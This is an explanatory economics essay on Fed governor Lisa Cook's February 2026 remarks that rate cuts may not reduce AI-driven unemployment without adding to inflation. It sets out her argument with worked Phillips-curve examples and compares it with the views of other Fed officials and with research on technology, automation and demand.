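# Lisa Cook's February 2026 argument that rate cuts may not cure unemployment caused by AI

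## What did Lisa Cook say, and what was the setting?

On 24 February 2026 Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the US Federal Reserve, opened a panel on artificial intelligence (AI) and productivity at the annual policy conference of the National Association for Business Economics in Washington. Five sentences near the end of her roughly thousand-word remarks drew the headlines. In them she argued that AI could cause unemployment that the Fed may be unable to reduce without adding to inflation, and that education, workforce and other policies outside the Fed's powers may suit the problem better.

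### The Fed and its vocabulary

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove one only "for cause", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). A larger group, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), sets interest rates. Nineteen officials take part and twelve vote, including Cook (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026).

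The FOMC votes on the policy rate, or federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. Mortgage, car-loan and business rates tend to follow it. A cut makes borrowing cheaper, so households and firms spend more, and the firms that sell to them hire. A rise does the opposite. Economists call this demand-side policy because it works by raising or lowering total spending, and it has no direct effect on workers' skills.

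Congress has given the Fed two main goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which Fed officials call the dual mandate. The Fed interprets stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year. In an ordinary recession, jobs are scarce and inflation is falling, so an interest rate cut serves both goals. The goals conflict when unemployment and inflation are both too high.

How much a rate cut can help depends on slack, meaning workers and equipment that more spending could put to use without pushing up inflation. Cyclical unemployment, which comes from too little total spending, counts as slack. Structural unemployment remains even when spending is adequate, because workers do not match the available jobs or employers want fewer workers. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. Economists can only estimate it, and it can change. Suppose the natural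 rate is 4 percent and actual unemployment is 6 percent. More spending could then lower unemployment by about two points before inflation began to rise. If the natural rate has risen to 6 percent, the same 6 percent unemployment includes no slack.

The neutral rate, often written r*, is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. A policy rate below it pushes spending up, and a policy rate above it holds spending down. The neutral rate is different from the natural rate of unemployment, although the names are similar and both are hard to estimate.

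Cook has been a Federal Reserve governor since May 2022. She says in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026) that she spent the two decades before she joined the Board researching the economics of innovation, and used machine learning in her work. President Trump tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to block him from removing her while the case continues, according to The New York Sun's *Supreme Court Allows Lisa Cook To Remain at Fed*. ABC News reports in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) that a White House committee is now weighing a second attempt to fire her, and that Cook has declined to appear at its December hearing.

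### The speech

Cook began with what AI might add to the economy. She drew on the economist Paul Romer's theory that growth depends on ideas. Because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, anything that speeds up the creation of ideas can raise growth. Cook argued that AI combines existing knowledge quickly and gives non-experts analytical tools, which lets more people invent things and start firms. She said this would lead to new tasks and occupations, many of them impossible to imagine today. As evidence, she said that 60 percent of today's occupations, including airplane designer and cybersecurity analyst, did not exist in 1940.

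Cook described the 60 percent as a share of occupations, but in her source it is a share of workers. Her footnote leads to *New Frontiers* (2024), in which Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the index that Census Bureau staff use to sort the job descriptions people write on their forms. The index lists about 30,000 occupational titles, far more than the few hundred occupations in published census tables, and new editions add titles such as "Technician, fingernail" (2000) and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" (2018). Autor and colleagues estimated that the majority of current employment is in specialties that appeared after 1940. A web summary of the 2022 working-paper version puts the share at 60 percent as of 2018.

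The slip matters a little because a new title often marks a new specialty within an old line of work, or a niche that has grown, and only occasionally a new kind of activity. Airplane designer, which entered the index in 1950, is one of the exceptions. In the 1900 census, the Wright brothers both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. Cook's general point that new work has kept arriving still holds, but the paper's other findings are less encouraging. New titles appeared where inventions improved or extended what an occupation produces. Inventions that took over an occupation's tasks brought no new titles and reduced its employment. The effect of these task-replacing inventions also seems to have grown stronger since 1980, while the effect of the other kind has not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too imprecise to settle this.

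After discussing AI's promise, Cook turned to its risks. She cited Joseph Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction", in which new products and firms replace old ones, and said that the economy appears to be approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations". She warned that jobs might disappear before new ones arrive, raising unemployment and lowering labour force participation (the share of adults who have work or are looking for it).

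She credited this point to *Economic outlook* (2026), a speech she had given to the Economic Club of Miami on 4 February. She had said there that "job destruction may precede job creation" and that unemployment might rise in the meantime. She had not mentioned participation, so that half of the warning was new. It matters because people who give up looking for work are not counted as unemployed, so the headline rate would understate the harm. In Miami she had also worried about inflation, because the costs of AI investment might arrive well before the productivity gains that would help to hold prices down.

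Cook cited weaker demand for coders and rising unemployment among recent college graduates as evidence that the transition had begun. She said the graduates' unemployment had risen "at a time when" some employers were using AI for entry-level tasks, but stopped short of saying that AI caused the rise. She also noted that layoffs were few and overall unemployment was 4.3 percent, which is low by past standards. She had told her Miami audience that the average over the 50 years before the pandemic was 6.2 percent. She said it was too soon to see effects in the economy as a whole.

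Cook then raised two issues for monetary policy. She set out the first in five sentences. If AI continues to raise productivity, output could keep growing strongly while churn in the labour market pushes unemployment up. In such a boom, Cook said, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack". She inferred that "normal demand-side monetary policy may not be able to ameliorate" this kind of unemployment without also adding to inflationary pressure, so policymakers would have to trade one of their goals against the other. She said monetary policy would still have a role, but that education, workforce and other nonmonetary policies "may be better suited" because they can target the people affected. She did not name a programme, estimate how much unemployment she had in mind, or explain why unemployment in a boom might contain no slack.

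Her second issue was the neutral rate. Firms were already spending heavily on data centres and chips in anticipation of future gains, even though interest rates were high compared with the past 20 years. Because that investment was adding to demand, she thought the neutral rate might now be higher than before the pandemic. It could fall again once the productivity gains arrive more fully, or if the transition shifts income towards people who are already well off. She repeated twice that it was too early to observe the "exact contours" of the change.

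### Her words and the headlines

Curran (2026) reported the speech for Bloomberg in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. The headline includes Cook's "may" but omits her condition about inflation. She said that reducing AI-driven unemployment might raise inflation, which is a narrower claim than saying the Fed would be powerless against it, and easier to defend.

The Reuters wire report, *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*, departed further from Cook's text. It described unemployment "driven higher on a structural basis" and a central bank that may not be able to respond with "lower interest rates". Both phrases are the reporter's, and Cook's text contains neither "structural" nor "rate cuts". The report also described the Fed as unable to react without risking inflation, whereas Cook had said only that it may be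 unable to. Its quotation from Cook used an ellipsis to omit her clause granting monetary policy a role.

"Lower interest rates" is still a safe paraphrase, because the normal demand-side monetary policy response to unemployment is to cut the policy rate. "Structural" is more of an interpretation. It is a reasonable one, since unemployment without slack cannot be cyclical in the usual sense, but "churn" could just as easily describe people who spend some months between jobs as people whose skills no employer wants any more, and Cook did not say which she meant. Cook says in her first footnote that the views are her own and not necessarily those of her FOMC colleagues.

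Cook's phrase "in a productivity boom such as this" could refer to the boom she had just imagined in the speech or to one already under way. Her answer in the panel discussion makes the first reading more likely, because she said AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics. A policymaker who wanted to confirm that rising unemployment was part of an AI productivity boom could therefore wait years for the figures. Curran reported that Cook also said the Fed was already building AI into its forecasts, through AI's possible effects on the neutral rate and through data-centre investment.

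### The setting

The FOMC had cut the policy rate at each of its last three meetings of 2025. In late January 2026 it voted 10–2 to hold the rate steady, with Cook in the majority (Saphir 2026, *Fed’s Cook says it’s time to ‘wait and see’ on rates*). Cook gave her reasons in Miami a week later. Prices had risen by an estimated 2.9 percent over the year to December, and inflation had been above target for nearly five years. Progress on inflation had stalled, largely because tariffs had raised the price of imported goods. Unemployment, at 4.4 percent in December, had barely moved in six months. She judged the risks to be "tilted toward higher inflation". By the time she spoke in Washington, futures prices implied no further cut until at least the middle of the year. In her prepared remarks there, she gave no view on the next few meetings.

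Cook had already described weakness without slack in the Miami speech, when she discussed consumer sentiment. She gave four reasons why consumers were gloomier than the solid economy would suggest, including the uncertainty AI had brought to the job market. She said these reasons were real but did not point to "increased slack that we can tackle with our typical demand-side monetary policy". She was similarly cautious about slow job growth in late 2025. Employers had added only 50,000 jobs a month in November and December, but she thought this probably reflected a shrinking supply of workers, due to immigration policy and demographics, and not necessarily a weakening labour market. Three weeks later she applied the same caution to a future rise in unemployment.

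On Monday 23 February, the day before Cook spoke, a report by Citrini Research, a little-known firm, threw the stock market into turmoil. It described the risks that AI posed to various parts of the global economy. Cook's prepared text does not mention the report. Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, said at a separate event on Tuesday that it overstated the potential effect on employment. "AI is a tool," he said, according to Curran. "It's not going to replace us as human beings."

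Fed officials were also divided over what AI meant for interest rates. Reuters noted that some had argued better productivity could allow lower rates, while others worried that the investment boom would add to inflation, at least at first. In September the FOMC raised its policy rate, though Cook's audience might have expected another cut later in the year. The committee had a new chairman, Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed, and Rugaber reported that the increase came after the president had called for a cut.

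## Why might rate cuts fail against unemployment caused by AI?

A rate cut creates jobs by raising spending. It can do so without adding to inflation when unemployed people can do the jobs that the spending creates. Cook worries that AI could cause unemployment among people who can't do those jobs. A cut would then still raise spending, but it would raise wages and prices more and employment less.

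### From a rate cut to a new job

If the FOMC cuts the policy rate and mortgage rates follow, a couple who could not afford the payments on a new house now can. The builder who gets their order hires a carpenter, and the carpenter spends part of the wage in shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. More business projects become worth funding too. A warehouse that would earn its owner 6.5 percent a year is not worth building with money borrowed at 7 percent, but it is at 6. Cheaper borrowing also tends to push up share and house prices, and people who feel richer spend more. Much of this takes a year or longer.

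Whether a rate cut raises prices depends on who is available for work. After a slump in building, many carpenters are unemployed, so a builder can hire one at the going wage and has no reason to charge more for the house. If every carpenter already has a job, the builder has to offer higher pay to hire one from a competitor, who then has the same problem. The same rate cut then makes houses more expensive and hardly reduces unemployment.

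### Cook's argument in five premises

Cook compressed her reasoning into a few sentences. Written out in full, with the steps she left unsaid, it runs like this:

1. AI raises productivity, meaning output per worker. Cook states this as a condition.
2. Output stays strong. Cook states this as a possibility.
3. The workers whom AI displaces do not fit the jobs that are vacant. Cook leaves this implicit and mentions only "churn in the labor market".
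4. Unemployment therefore rises without any increase in slack. Cook states this, again as a possibility.
5. If the Fed adds to demand anyway, employers compete for the workers they can use, which bids up wages and then prices. Cook states the outcome, more inflationary pressure, but not how it comes about.

If all five hold, the Fed can lower unemployment only by accepting more inflation.

Cook's condition, "if AI continues to raise productivity", implies that AI is already raising it. But when Fed staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they found only small effects on productivity across the economy. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

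Strong growth and rising unemployment can occur together because employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If output grows by 2.5 percent in a year and each worker produces 3 percent more, employers need about 0.5 percent fewer workers. But this arithmetic doesn't rule out slack. If spending and output had also grown by 3 percent, employers could have kept everyone. A boom in productivity and output can therefore coincide with a shortage of demand, which rate cuts can treat.

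Cook needs the premise about vacancies to rule this out, and it is the one premise she doesn't state. Anyone who thinks AI would cause unemployment through a lack of demand will reject it. But the premise requires only that displaced workers take longer to find a suitable job than they used to, whatever the level of spending, not that they never find one.

### Vacancies and hiring

A hypothetical town has 100 unemployed coders and 100 vacancies for electricians. Nobody gets hired, because the coders can't wire a house and would need a long time to learn. If the Fed cuts rates, people order more houses, vacancies for electricians rise to 120, and employers offer existing electricians more money to switch jobs. Some coders find work too, because part of the new spending goes on software, and shops and delivery firms take on people with little training. But more of the spending ends up in higher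 pay and prices than if the 100 unemployed people had been electricians.

This problem would not show up in national totals. Cook said in Miami that there was slightly less than one vacancy per unemployed person, a ratio she called historically consistent with a solid labour market. The imaginary town has about the same ratio.

Wage pressure a little like the town's has since appeared. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, a talk at Stanford in May, Cook (2026) said that investment in data centres had raised demand for building workers and that pay in specialised construction trades had picked up notably. Three months earlier she had pointed to falling demand for coders. One would expect these opposite pressures if there were a mismatch between workers and jobs, but pay rises for electricians do not show that coders are failing to find other work.

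Mismatch can raise unemployment without extra layoffs, because it slows hiring. The unemployment rate settles at s / (s + f), where s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work each month. At that rate, as many people enter unemployment as leave it. For example, if s is 1.5 percent and f is 34 percent, unemployment settles at 4.2 percent and the average search lasts about three months. If f falls to 26 percent while s stays the same, unemployment settles at 5.5 percent and the average search lasts about a month longer.

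US data show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more steeply in occupations with many tasks AI can perform, particularly for young workers. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, traced this to longer job searches and found that people in these occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster. Mismatch would lengthen searches, but so would a shortage of vacancies.

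Employers may also be delaying hiring. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said that firms were still working out what AI would and would not do for them, and would think about hiring after that, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026). Cheaper credit would do little to hurry such firms, but the delay could end without the Fed's help once they had worked this out.

### The Phillips curve, with numbers

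The Phillips curve puts a figure on the trade-off:

inflation = expected inflation − k(u − u*)

Here u is the unemployment rate and u* is its natural rate, so u − u* measures slack. Each point of slack that lasts a year holds inflation k points below what people expected. When unemployment is below its natural rate, u − u* is negative and inflation is higher than expected.

As an illustration, let k be 0.3 and suppose unemployment has risen to 5.5 percent from the 4.3 percent that Cook cited in February. Suppose also that the old natural rate was 4.2 percent, the median estimate among Fed officials at the time, according to Reuters' *Bostic says Fed cannot offset possible rise in structural unemployment* (2026).

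If the natural rate is still 4.2 percent, the labor market has 1.3 points of slack, and inflation is about 0.4 points below expectations. The Fed can then cut rates until unemployment is back at 4.2 percent. Inflation rises as unemployment falls, but only to the rate people expected.

Now suppose AI has raised the natural rate to 5.5 percent. Unemployment is the same as before, but there is no slack, and inflation already equals expected inflation. If the Fed pushes unemployment down to 4.2 percent and holds it there, inflation exceeds expectations by 0.3 × 1.3, or about 0.4 points. When people expect this year's inflation to match last year's, inflation rises by that amount every year. If it starts at 2.0 percent, it goes to 2.4, then 2.8, then 3.2, and keeps rising for as long as the Fed holds unemployment at 4.2 percent.

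A mixed case seems at least as likely as the two extremes. AI might have raised the natural rate only halfway, to 4.85 percent. Rate cuts could then safely reverse half of the rise in unemployment.

| Natural rate (u*) | Unemployment that cuts can remove without pushing inflation above expectations | Inflation added each year if the Fed holds unemployment at 4.2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 percent | 1.3 points | none |
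| 4.85 percent | 0.65 points | about 0.2 points |
| 5.5 percent | none | about 0.4 points |

The yearly increases in the last column depend heavily on how people form expectations. If households and firms trust the Fed and keep expecting 2 percent inflation, then even with a natural rate of 5.5 percent, inflation rises once, to 2.4 percent, and stays there. Many people would accept that small increase in exchange for unemployment 1.3 points lower, which means roughly two million fewer unemployed people in a labour force of about 170 million.

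Cook worries that this trust might not last. She told her Miami audience that longer-run expectations had been stable, but that inflation was more likely to become entrenched in them the longer it stayed above target. At Stanford, she explained that this could happen as firms build past shocks into their prices and workers build them into their wage demands. The Fed would also be starting from higher inflation than the 2 percent in the example. *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026) reported that inflation was 3.4 percent in August 2026 and had been above target for more than five and a half years. From there, the same policy with the same backward-looking expectations would take inflation to 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 percent.

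With expectations of that kind, the gain in jobs is also temporary. Suppose that after three years the Fed decides to bring inflation back from 3.2 to 2 percent. Unemployment would then have to stay at 6.8 percent for three years, as far above the natural rate as it had been below it.

The result also depends on k, which is hard to estimate. With k at 0.1, holding unemployment at 4.2 percent would raise inflation by only 0.13 points a year, though that inflation would also take longer to remove. The formula also leaves out production costs. If AI lowered them quickly, inflation might stay near 2 percent for some time even while the Fed held unemployment below its natural rate.

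### People who stop looking

Cook's warning about falling participation matters here because the unemployment rate in the formula doesn't count people who stop looking for work. In a labour force of 1,000 people, of whom 945 have jobs and 55 are looking, unemployment is 5.5 percent. If 14 of the 55 stop looking, 41 unemployed people remain in a labour force of 986, and the rate drops to 4.2 percent even though employment is still 945.

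If enough displaced workers stopped looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would return to its old level, and the Fed would appear to have nothing left to do. If those who gave up were the hardest to match with a job, the natural rate of unemployment would fall too. Unemployment could then equal its natural rate, and inflation could be on target, even though fewer people were working than before AI displaced anyone.

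### Barr's three scenarios

A week before Cook's speech, another Fed governor, Michael Barr, set out a fuller version of the same idea. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) described three ways AI might develop.

Under gradual adoption, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a little faster. Productivity grows about as strongly as it did around 2000, or more so. Unemployment may rise somewhat for a while because workers' skills don't match the available jobs, but people change what they study and many workers retrain successfully. The natural rate of unemployment in the Phillips curve rises and later falls.

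Barr called the second scenario a "jobless boom". In it, AI agents take over many professional and service occupations, while robots and self-driving vehicles do the same in factories and transport. Most of the work left for people is in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in jobs where customers want to deal with a person. Layoffs soar, and over time people leave the labour force because "a large share of the population is essentially unemployable".

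In the last scenario, AI progress stalls, perhaps because training data, electricity or capital runs short, and the main risk is then to the financial sector rather than the labour market.

Barr judged that the research so far fits gradual adoption best, and his base case was disruption that is painful but fairly short. He also considered the possibility that AI would permanently reduce demand for many kinds of work. Unemployment could then be higher "even when the economy is healthy and operating close to its potential". He called this a "structural rise in the natural rate of unemployment" and said that it would certainly need policies from outside the central bank. Cook did not mention the natural rate in her February speech, but at Stanford she said that unemployment of 4.3 percent was in line with estimates of it.

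The two governors may have had different lengths of time in mind. Barr tied the rise in the natural rate to a "large and long-lasting dislocation", while Cook spoke of an "unemployment spell", which suggests something temporary. Her argument holds in both cases, because a rate cut adds to inflation whenever it pushes unemployment below the current natural rate, even if that rate later falls.

The jobless boom only partly fits Cook's premises. Mismatch requires vacancies that the unemployed can't fill. If employers want fewer workers of almost every kind, there would be few vacancies, and competition for the remaining jobs would tend to hold wages down. Extra spending would then cause inflation only if it ran into some other shortage, such as a shortage of electricity, chips, or workers in the few trades that AI had not reached. Barr's scenario allows for such shortages, but he did not explain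 this step.

Cook's argument might not apply if AI stalled. A collapse in AI investment would reduce total spending and cause cyclical unemployment, the kind that rate cuts suit. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, raised this possibility at a conference in November. He said that expected returns on AI could fall and lower share prices, which would slow the economy and bring "a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). People might well blame AI for those job losses, but rate cuts could still reduce them.

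### Bostic's changed message

In an interview Reuters published on the day of Cook's speech, Raphael Bostic, the outgoing president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, said "we could potentially be in a transformational period" in which "employers don't need as many workers as they did before". Such a change would raise the unemployment rate that the Fed treats as full employment.

Bostic told Reuters that, because of structural change, an unchanged unemployment figure now meant something different about the economy. In the worked example, unemployment of 5.5 percent is a reason to cut rates if the natural rate is 4.2 percent, but not if the natural rate is also 5.5 percent. Bostic thought the Fed should take this into account when setting rates, and he argued that borrowing costs therefore did not need to fall much further, if at all. His conclusion hardly depended on this argument in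 February, because unemployment in January was only 0.1 percentage points above officials' existing estimate of the long-run rate.

Bostic also warned that treating a structural problem with rate cuts could leave the Fed with "both of our mandate measures" going the wrong way. This could happen over several years. In the example, the cut raises inflation but lowers unemployment at first. Once people come to expect higher inflation, the Fed has to raise rates to bring it down, and unemployment can climb while inflation is still too high.

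Bostic said in the interview that potential weakness in the labour market was the explicit motive for the three rate cuts of 2025, and that the signs of it were in "the niches", such as people just out of college and African-American workers. In the same report, new graduates' trouble finding jobs is presented as a sign that a structural shift may be under way. If AI is causing that trouble, then by Bostic's own reasoning it was a poor reason to cut rates. Barr acknowledged that policymakers could find it difficult to tell structural from cyclical changes as they happen.

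### A trade-off, with some effect on jobs

Under this argument, rate cuts can still lower unemployment. In the worked example, the Fed can lower it to 4.2 percent whatever the natural rate is, but the resulting inflation depends on the natural rate.

Others have made a stronger claim than Cook. *The Fed's Wait-and-See Approach to AI Can't Last*, a column published by Advisor Perspectives in November 2025, called the short-term interest rate "beside the point" in a structural shift because the Fed can't always find jobs for the unemployable. Barr also used firmer wording than Cook, saying that monetary policy "cannot address" the structural factors behind long-run employment. His statement is compatible with her view, because a central bank may be able to hold unemployment below its natural rate for a few years without being able to change the natural rate itself.

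Cook's other statements in 2026 confirm that she expects rate cuts to affect employment. In Miami she said that the previous year's three cuts would continue to support the labour market. At Stanford she said she would be prepared to lower the policy rate if the labour market deteriorated and to raise it if inflation did not come down. She made no exception for job losses caused by AI.

Her preference for targeted policies is consistent with her argument in September against using interest rates to fight inflation confined to chips and software. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, quotes her as saying, "Our tools are too blunt to target narrow sectors." That bluntness is also a drawback when unemployment is concentrated in a few occupations. A rate cut large enough to get the coders in the imaginary town rehired would also raise demand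 for electricians, who were already scarce.

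## When would unemployment caused by AI respond to rate cuts?

A rate cut could reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding much to inflation if total spending was too low for the displaced workers to find jobs elsewhere. Cook inferred that there may be no slack behind unemployment in a productivity boom, but economists have described several ways there could be plenty, even when a new technology set off the layoffs.

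Most of the people cited here were not arguing with Cook. Some of the research is decades older than her speech, and Waller's remark on the day of the speech was about Citrini Research. Continuum Economics' investor note *AI, Fed and Inflation and Disinflation Risks* (2026) does cite her, but it reports her views on hiring and the neutral rate without disputing her conclusion about rate cuts.

### The same orders with fewer workers

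Suppose a furniture maker has 100 workers who each make ten tables a week, and weekly orders for 1,000 tables. New software raises output per worker by 3 percent, so 97 people can now fill the orders. If the firm cut its price by 3 percent and customers spent as much as before, they would buy about 1,030 tables and all 100 workers would keep their jobs. But firms change prices slowly, and in the meantime three people are out of work. If every other firm is in the same position, nobody hires them. A rate cut that raised spending by 3 percent would bring orders to about 1,030 tables at the old price, and the firm would need all 100 workers again.

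Galí's *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999) looked for this pattern in data on productivity and hours worked. He separated the effects of technology from those of everything else by assuming that only technology can permanently change output per hour. Hours fell after technology improved and stayed down for some time. He found a similar result in most of the G7 economies.

Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, reached a similar result without that assumption. They started with the output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. This figure overstates technological improvement in a boom, because firms work people and machines harder. Basu and his colleagues used changes in hours per worker to estimate this effect and remove it from the data for 29 industries. In the year that technology improved, hours and business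 investment fell sharply while output hardly moved. Hours recovered over the next two years. After a 1 percent improvement, output ended up about 1.5 percent higher.

Prices fell too, by about half a percent at first and 1 percent in all. Basu and colleagues consider this the best evidence that the Fed eased too little. The policy rate fell by about a percentage point in the first year, but if the Fed had raised spending in line with what the economy could now produce, the price level would not have changed. The Fed faces no trade-off in this situation, because the same rate cut restores jobs and stops prices from falling. Basu and colleagues think the Fed fell short because better technology is hard to recognise as it arrives, and because the Fed prefers to move rates gradually.

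They also tested an explanation much closer to Cook's. Technology improves faster in some industries than in others, so hours might fall while workers move between them. When they added a measure of how uneven the improvements were each year to their calculations, the estimated effect of technology barely changed. That counts against mismatch as the cause in their data, though they concede that the test is not rigorous. The test also compares industries, whereas AI affects particular occupations. Coders work in banks, hospitals and shops, so a comparison of industries could easily miss their difficulties.

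Other economists have disputed the finding itself. Basu and colleagues report that Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson used Galí's method with the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate, and found that better technology raises hours at once. A published comment on Galí's article, also titled *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, showed that standard theory can produce a fall in employment even without slow-moving prices. If employment falls for that reason, rate cuts would not fix it. The best evidence for the slow-price explanation comes from Italy, where Marchetti and Nucci found that only firms whose prices stay fixed for a year or more cut hours when their technology improves.

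This channel probably explains little of what Cook was worried about. It should come with falling inflation, or at least with lower inflation than people expected. But US inflation was already well above target and accelerated in October 2026, as Rugaber reported. Basu and colleagues also found that hours worked recover within about two years, so a rate cut would have to come early to help, though Galí found a more persistent decline. These studies also cover technology in general, much of which makes workers more productive without taking over their tasks.

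### Lost salaries and lost sales

People who lose a salary cut their spending, and the firms they used to buy from may then lay off workers too. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the report that unsettled the stock market the day before Cook spoke, describes an extreme version of this in a memo dated June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. White-collar workers, who in the memo account for half of employment and about three quarters of discretionary consumer spending, have lost jobs or taken worse ones. Firms whose sales fall spend more on AI to protect their margins, and so lay off more people. Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface.

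A large part of the unemployment in Citrini Research's memo is cyclical by the definitions economists use, although Citrini wrote that the cause of the slump "was not cyclical". In an ordinary recession, builders put up too many houses, construction slows, interest rates fall and building resumes. Lower rates would not stop AI from improving, but they can still make up for missing spending, which causes much of the unemployment in the memo. In the memo's October 2026, well before the worst of the slump, there are already about 1.7 unemployed people for every vacancy, far more than when Cook gave her Miami speech. Continuum Economics similarly thinks Barr's scenario of rapid adoption could cause a cyclical recession in which the Fed "slashes policy rates".

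However, the memo's accounting leaves out the fact that somebody has to buy what AI produces. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities made this point in a reply, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in the Fortune article *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. If AI lowers costs, prices fall and customers can afford more, or profits rise and their owners invest, spend or pay tax on them. Total spending would collapse only if labour income collapsed and owners spent almost nothing of what they gained. Flight added that replacing white-collar workers on this scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, which would raise the price of computing until some people were cheaper than the machines.

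Flight's argument is also a problem for Cook's critics. If profits do get spent, demand stays strong, as Cook supposed, and the critics lose this reason to expect slack. But spending can still weaken without collapsing if income moves from people who spend nearly all of it to people who save a lot. Lichtenberg also reports a comparison with the "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per head rose and wages stagnated.

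Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why firms wouldn't hold back even if they could see this coming. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the lost sales. With their illustrative values and a wage of $100, AI does the job for $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income from a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the rest in the industry, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales. Every firm has the same incentive, and with these values and very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as would be best for the firms' owners as a group.

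They propose a tax on automation. A rate cut is not among the six policies they compare, and their basic model wouldn't support one. Firms in the model always produce the same amount, so weaker spending lowers prices but not output. Workers lose their jobs because AI is cheaper, and extra spending would raise prices without getting them rehired. Layoffs can therefore reduce demand without creating unemployment that more demand would cure.

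### An AI slump, or a boom with inflation

The model in Fornaro and Wolf (2026), *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, includes a central bank, workers who spend everything they earn, and capitalists who own the machines and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly. AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, which raises how much the economy could produce but moves income towards capitalists.

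In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and eventually raises output at full employment by 10 percent. If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, that extra output never appears. Workers buy less, and firms expect poor sales and don't invest. This weak demand raises unemployment, and by the model's formula output ends up about 7 percent lower than before AI. If the central bank instead maintains full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative and say they are not predicting a slump.

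Cook herself had said that a shift of income towards well-off people could lower the neutral rate. A policy rate that used to be about right would then be too high, and unemployment would rise until the Fed cut the rate.

The results so far support her critics, but the model also produces the trade-off she warned of, even without any mismatch between workers and vacancies. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the going wage. They will employ everyone only if pay falls relative to prices. Since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead. In the first years, the central bank can therefore maintain full employment only by allowing a burst of inflation, and keeping prices steady would cause unemployment. Later, as firms build up their capital, productivity gains outweigh this effect and inflation dips slightly below target.

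The model doesn't support cutting rates at the start either. Firms invest heavily to take advantage of AI, partly because they expect the central bank to support their sales later. This investment at first raises the interest rate that keeps everyone employed, and that rate drops below its old level only once the boom is over. The policy rate may then have to fall as far as zero, and if that isn't low enough, unemployment persists. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would make workers cheaper to employ and give them more to spend.

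### Cheap credit and automation

A rate cut can also encourage the automation that puts people out of work. In an earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), Fornaro and Wolf model firms that choose between machines and workers according to cost. Lower rates make machines cheaper to finance, so more tasks become worth automating. Lower rates also increase spending, which creates jobs, and this effect can be larger or smaller than the jobs lost to automation. The spending comes first because machines take time to install, and a rate change is likely to affect automation much only if it lasts into the medium run.

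They don't conclude that monetary policy should be tight. Their model has two ways to reach full employment. With high interest rates and weak demand, firms automate little and employ everyone at low wages. With low rates and strong demand, firms automate a lot, and workers are productive and well paid. When technology makes more tasks automatable, lasting unemployment can follow unless monetary or fiscal policy raises spending enough to prevent it. Keynes made much the same argument in 1930.

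How strongly automation responds to interest rates is uncertain. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, argues that standard models exaggerate how readily firms replace machines with workers when credit tightens. If firms are equally slow to replace workers with machines when credit loosens, a rate cut would eliminate fewer jobs than those models imply. Firms may also need less credit to adopt AI than to buy robots, since an employer can replace a coder with a monthly AI subscription without taking out a loan. But the company that built the data centre may need a very large loan, so a rate cut could still make the subscription cheaper.

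### The end of the investment boom

At a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November 2026, Warsh warned about disappointing returns on AI. He was describing an ordinary slump in spending. Rugaber noted that Warsh spent more time on AI's risks than in earlier speeches, and that Fed staff had begun to work through different scenarios.

Rate cuts suit this case well. Many of the people who would lose their jobs first, such as electricians and builders on data-centre sites, have skills that house-building also needs, and house-building responds strongly to interest rates. A bust would also ease some of the pressure on prices. Several Fed officials say building AI infrastructure has made chips, electronic components, electricity and copper more expensive, and smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. With less of that demand, the Fed could cut rates with less risk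 of raising inflation than in late 2026, when many of its officials wanted to raise rates further.

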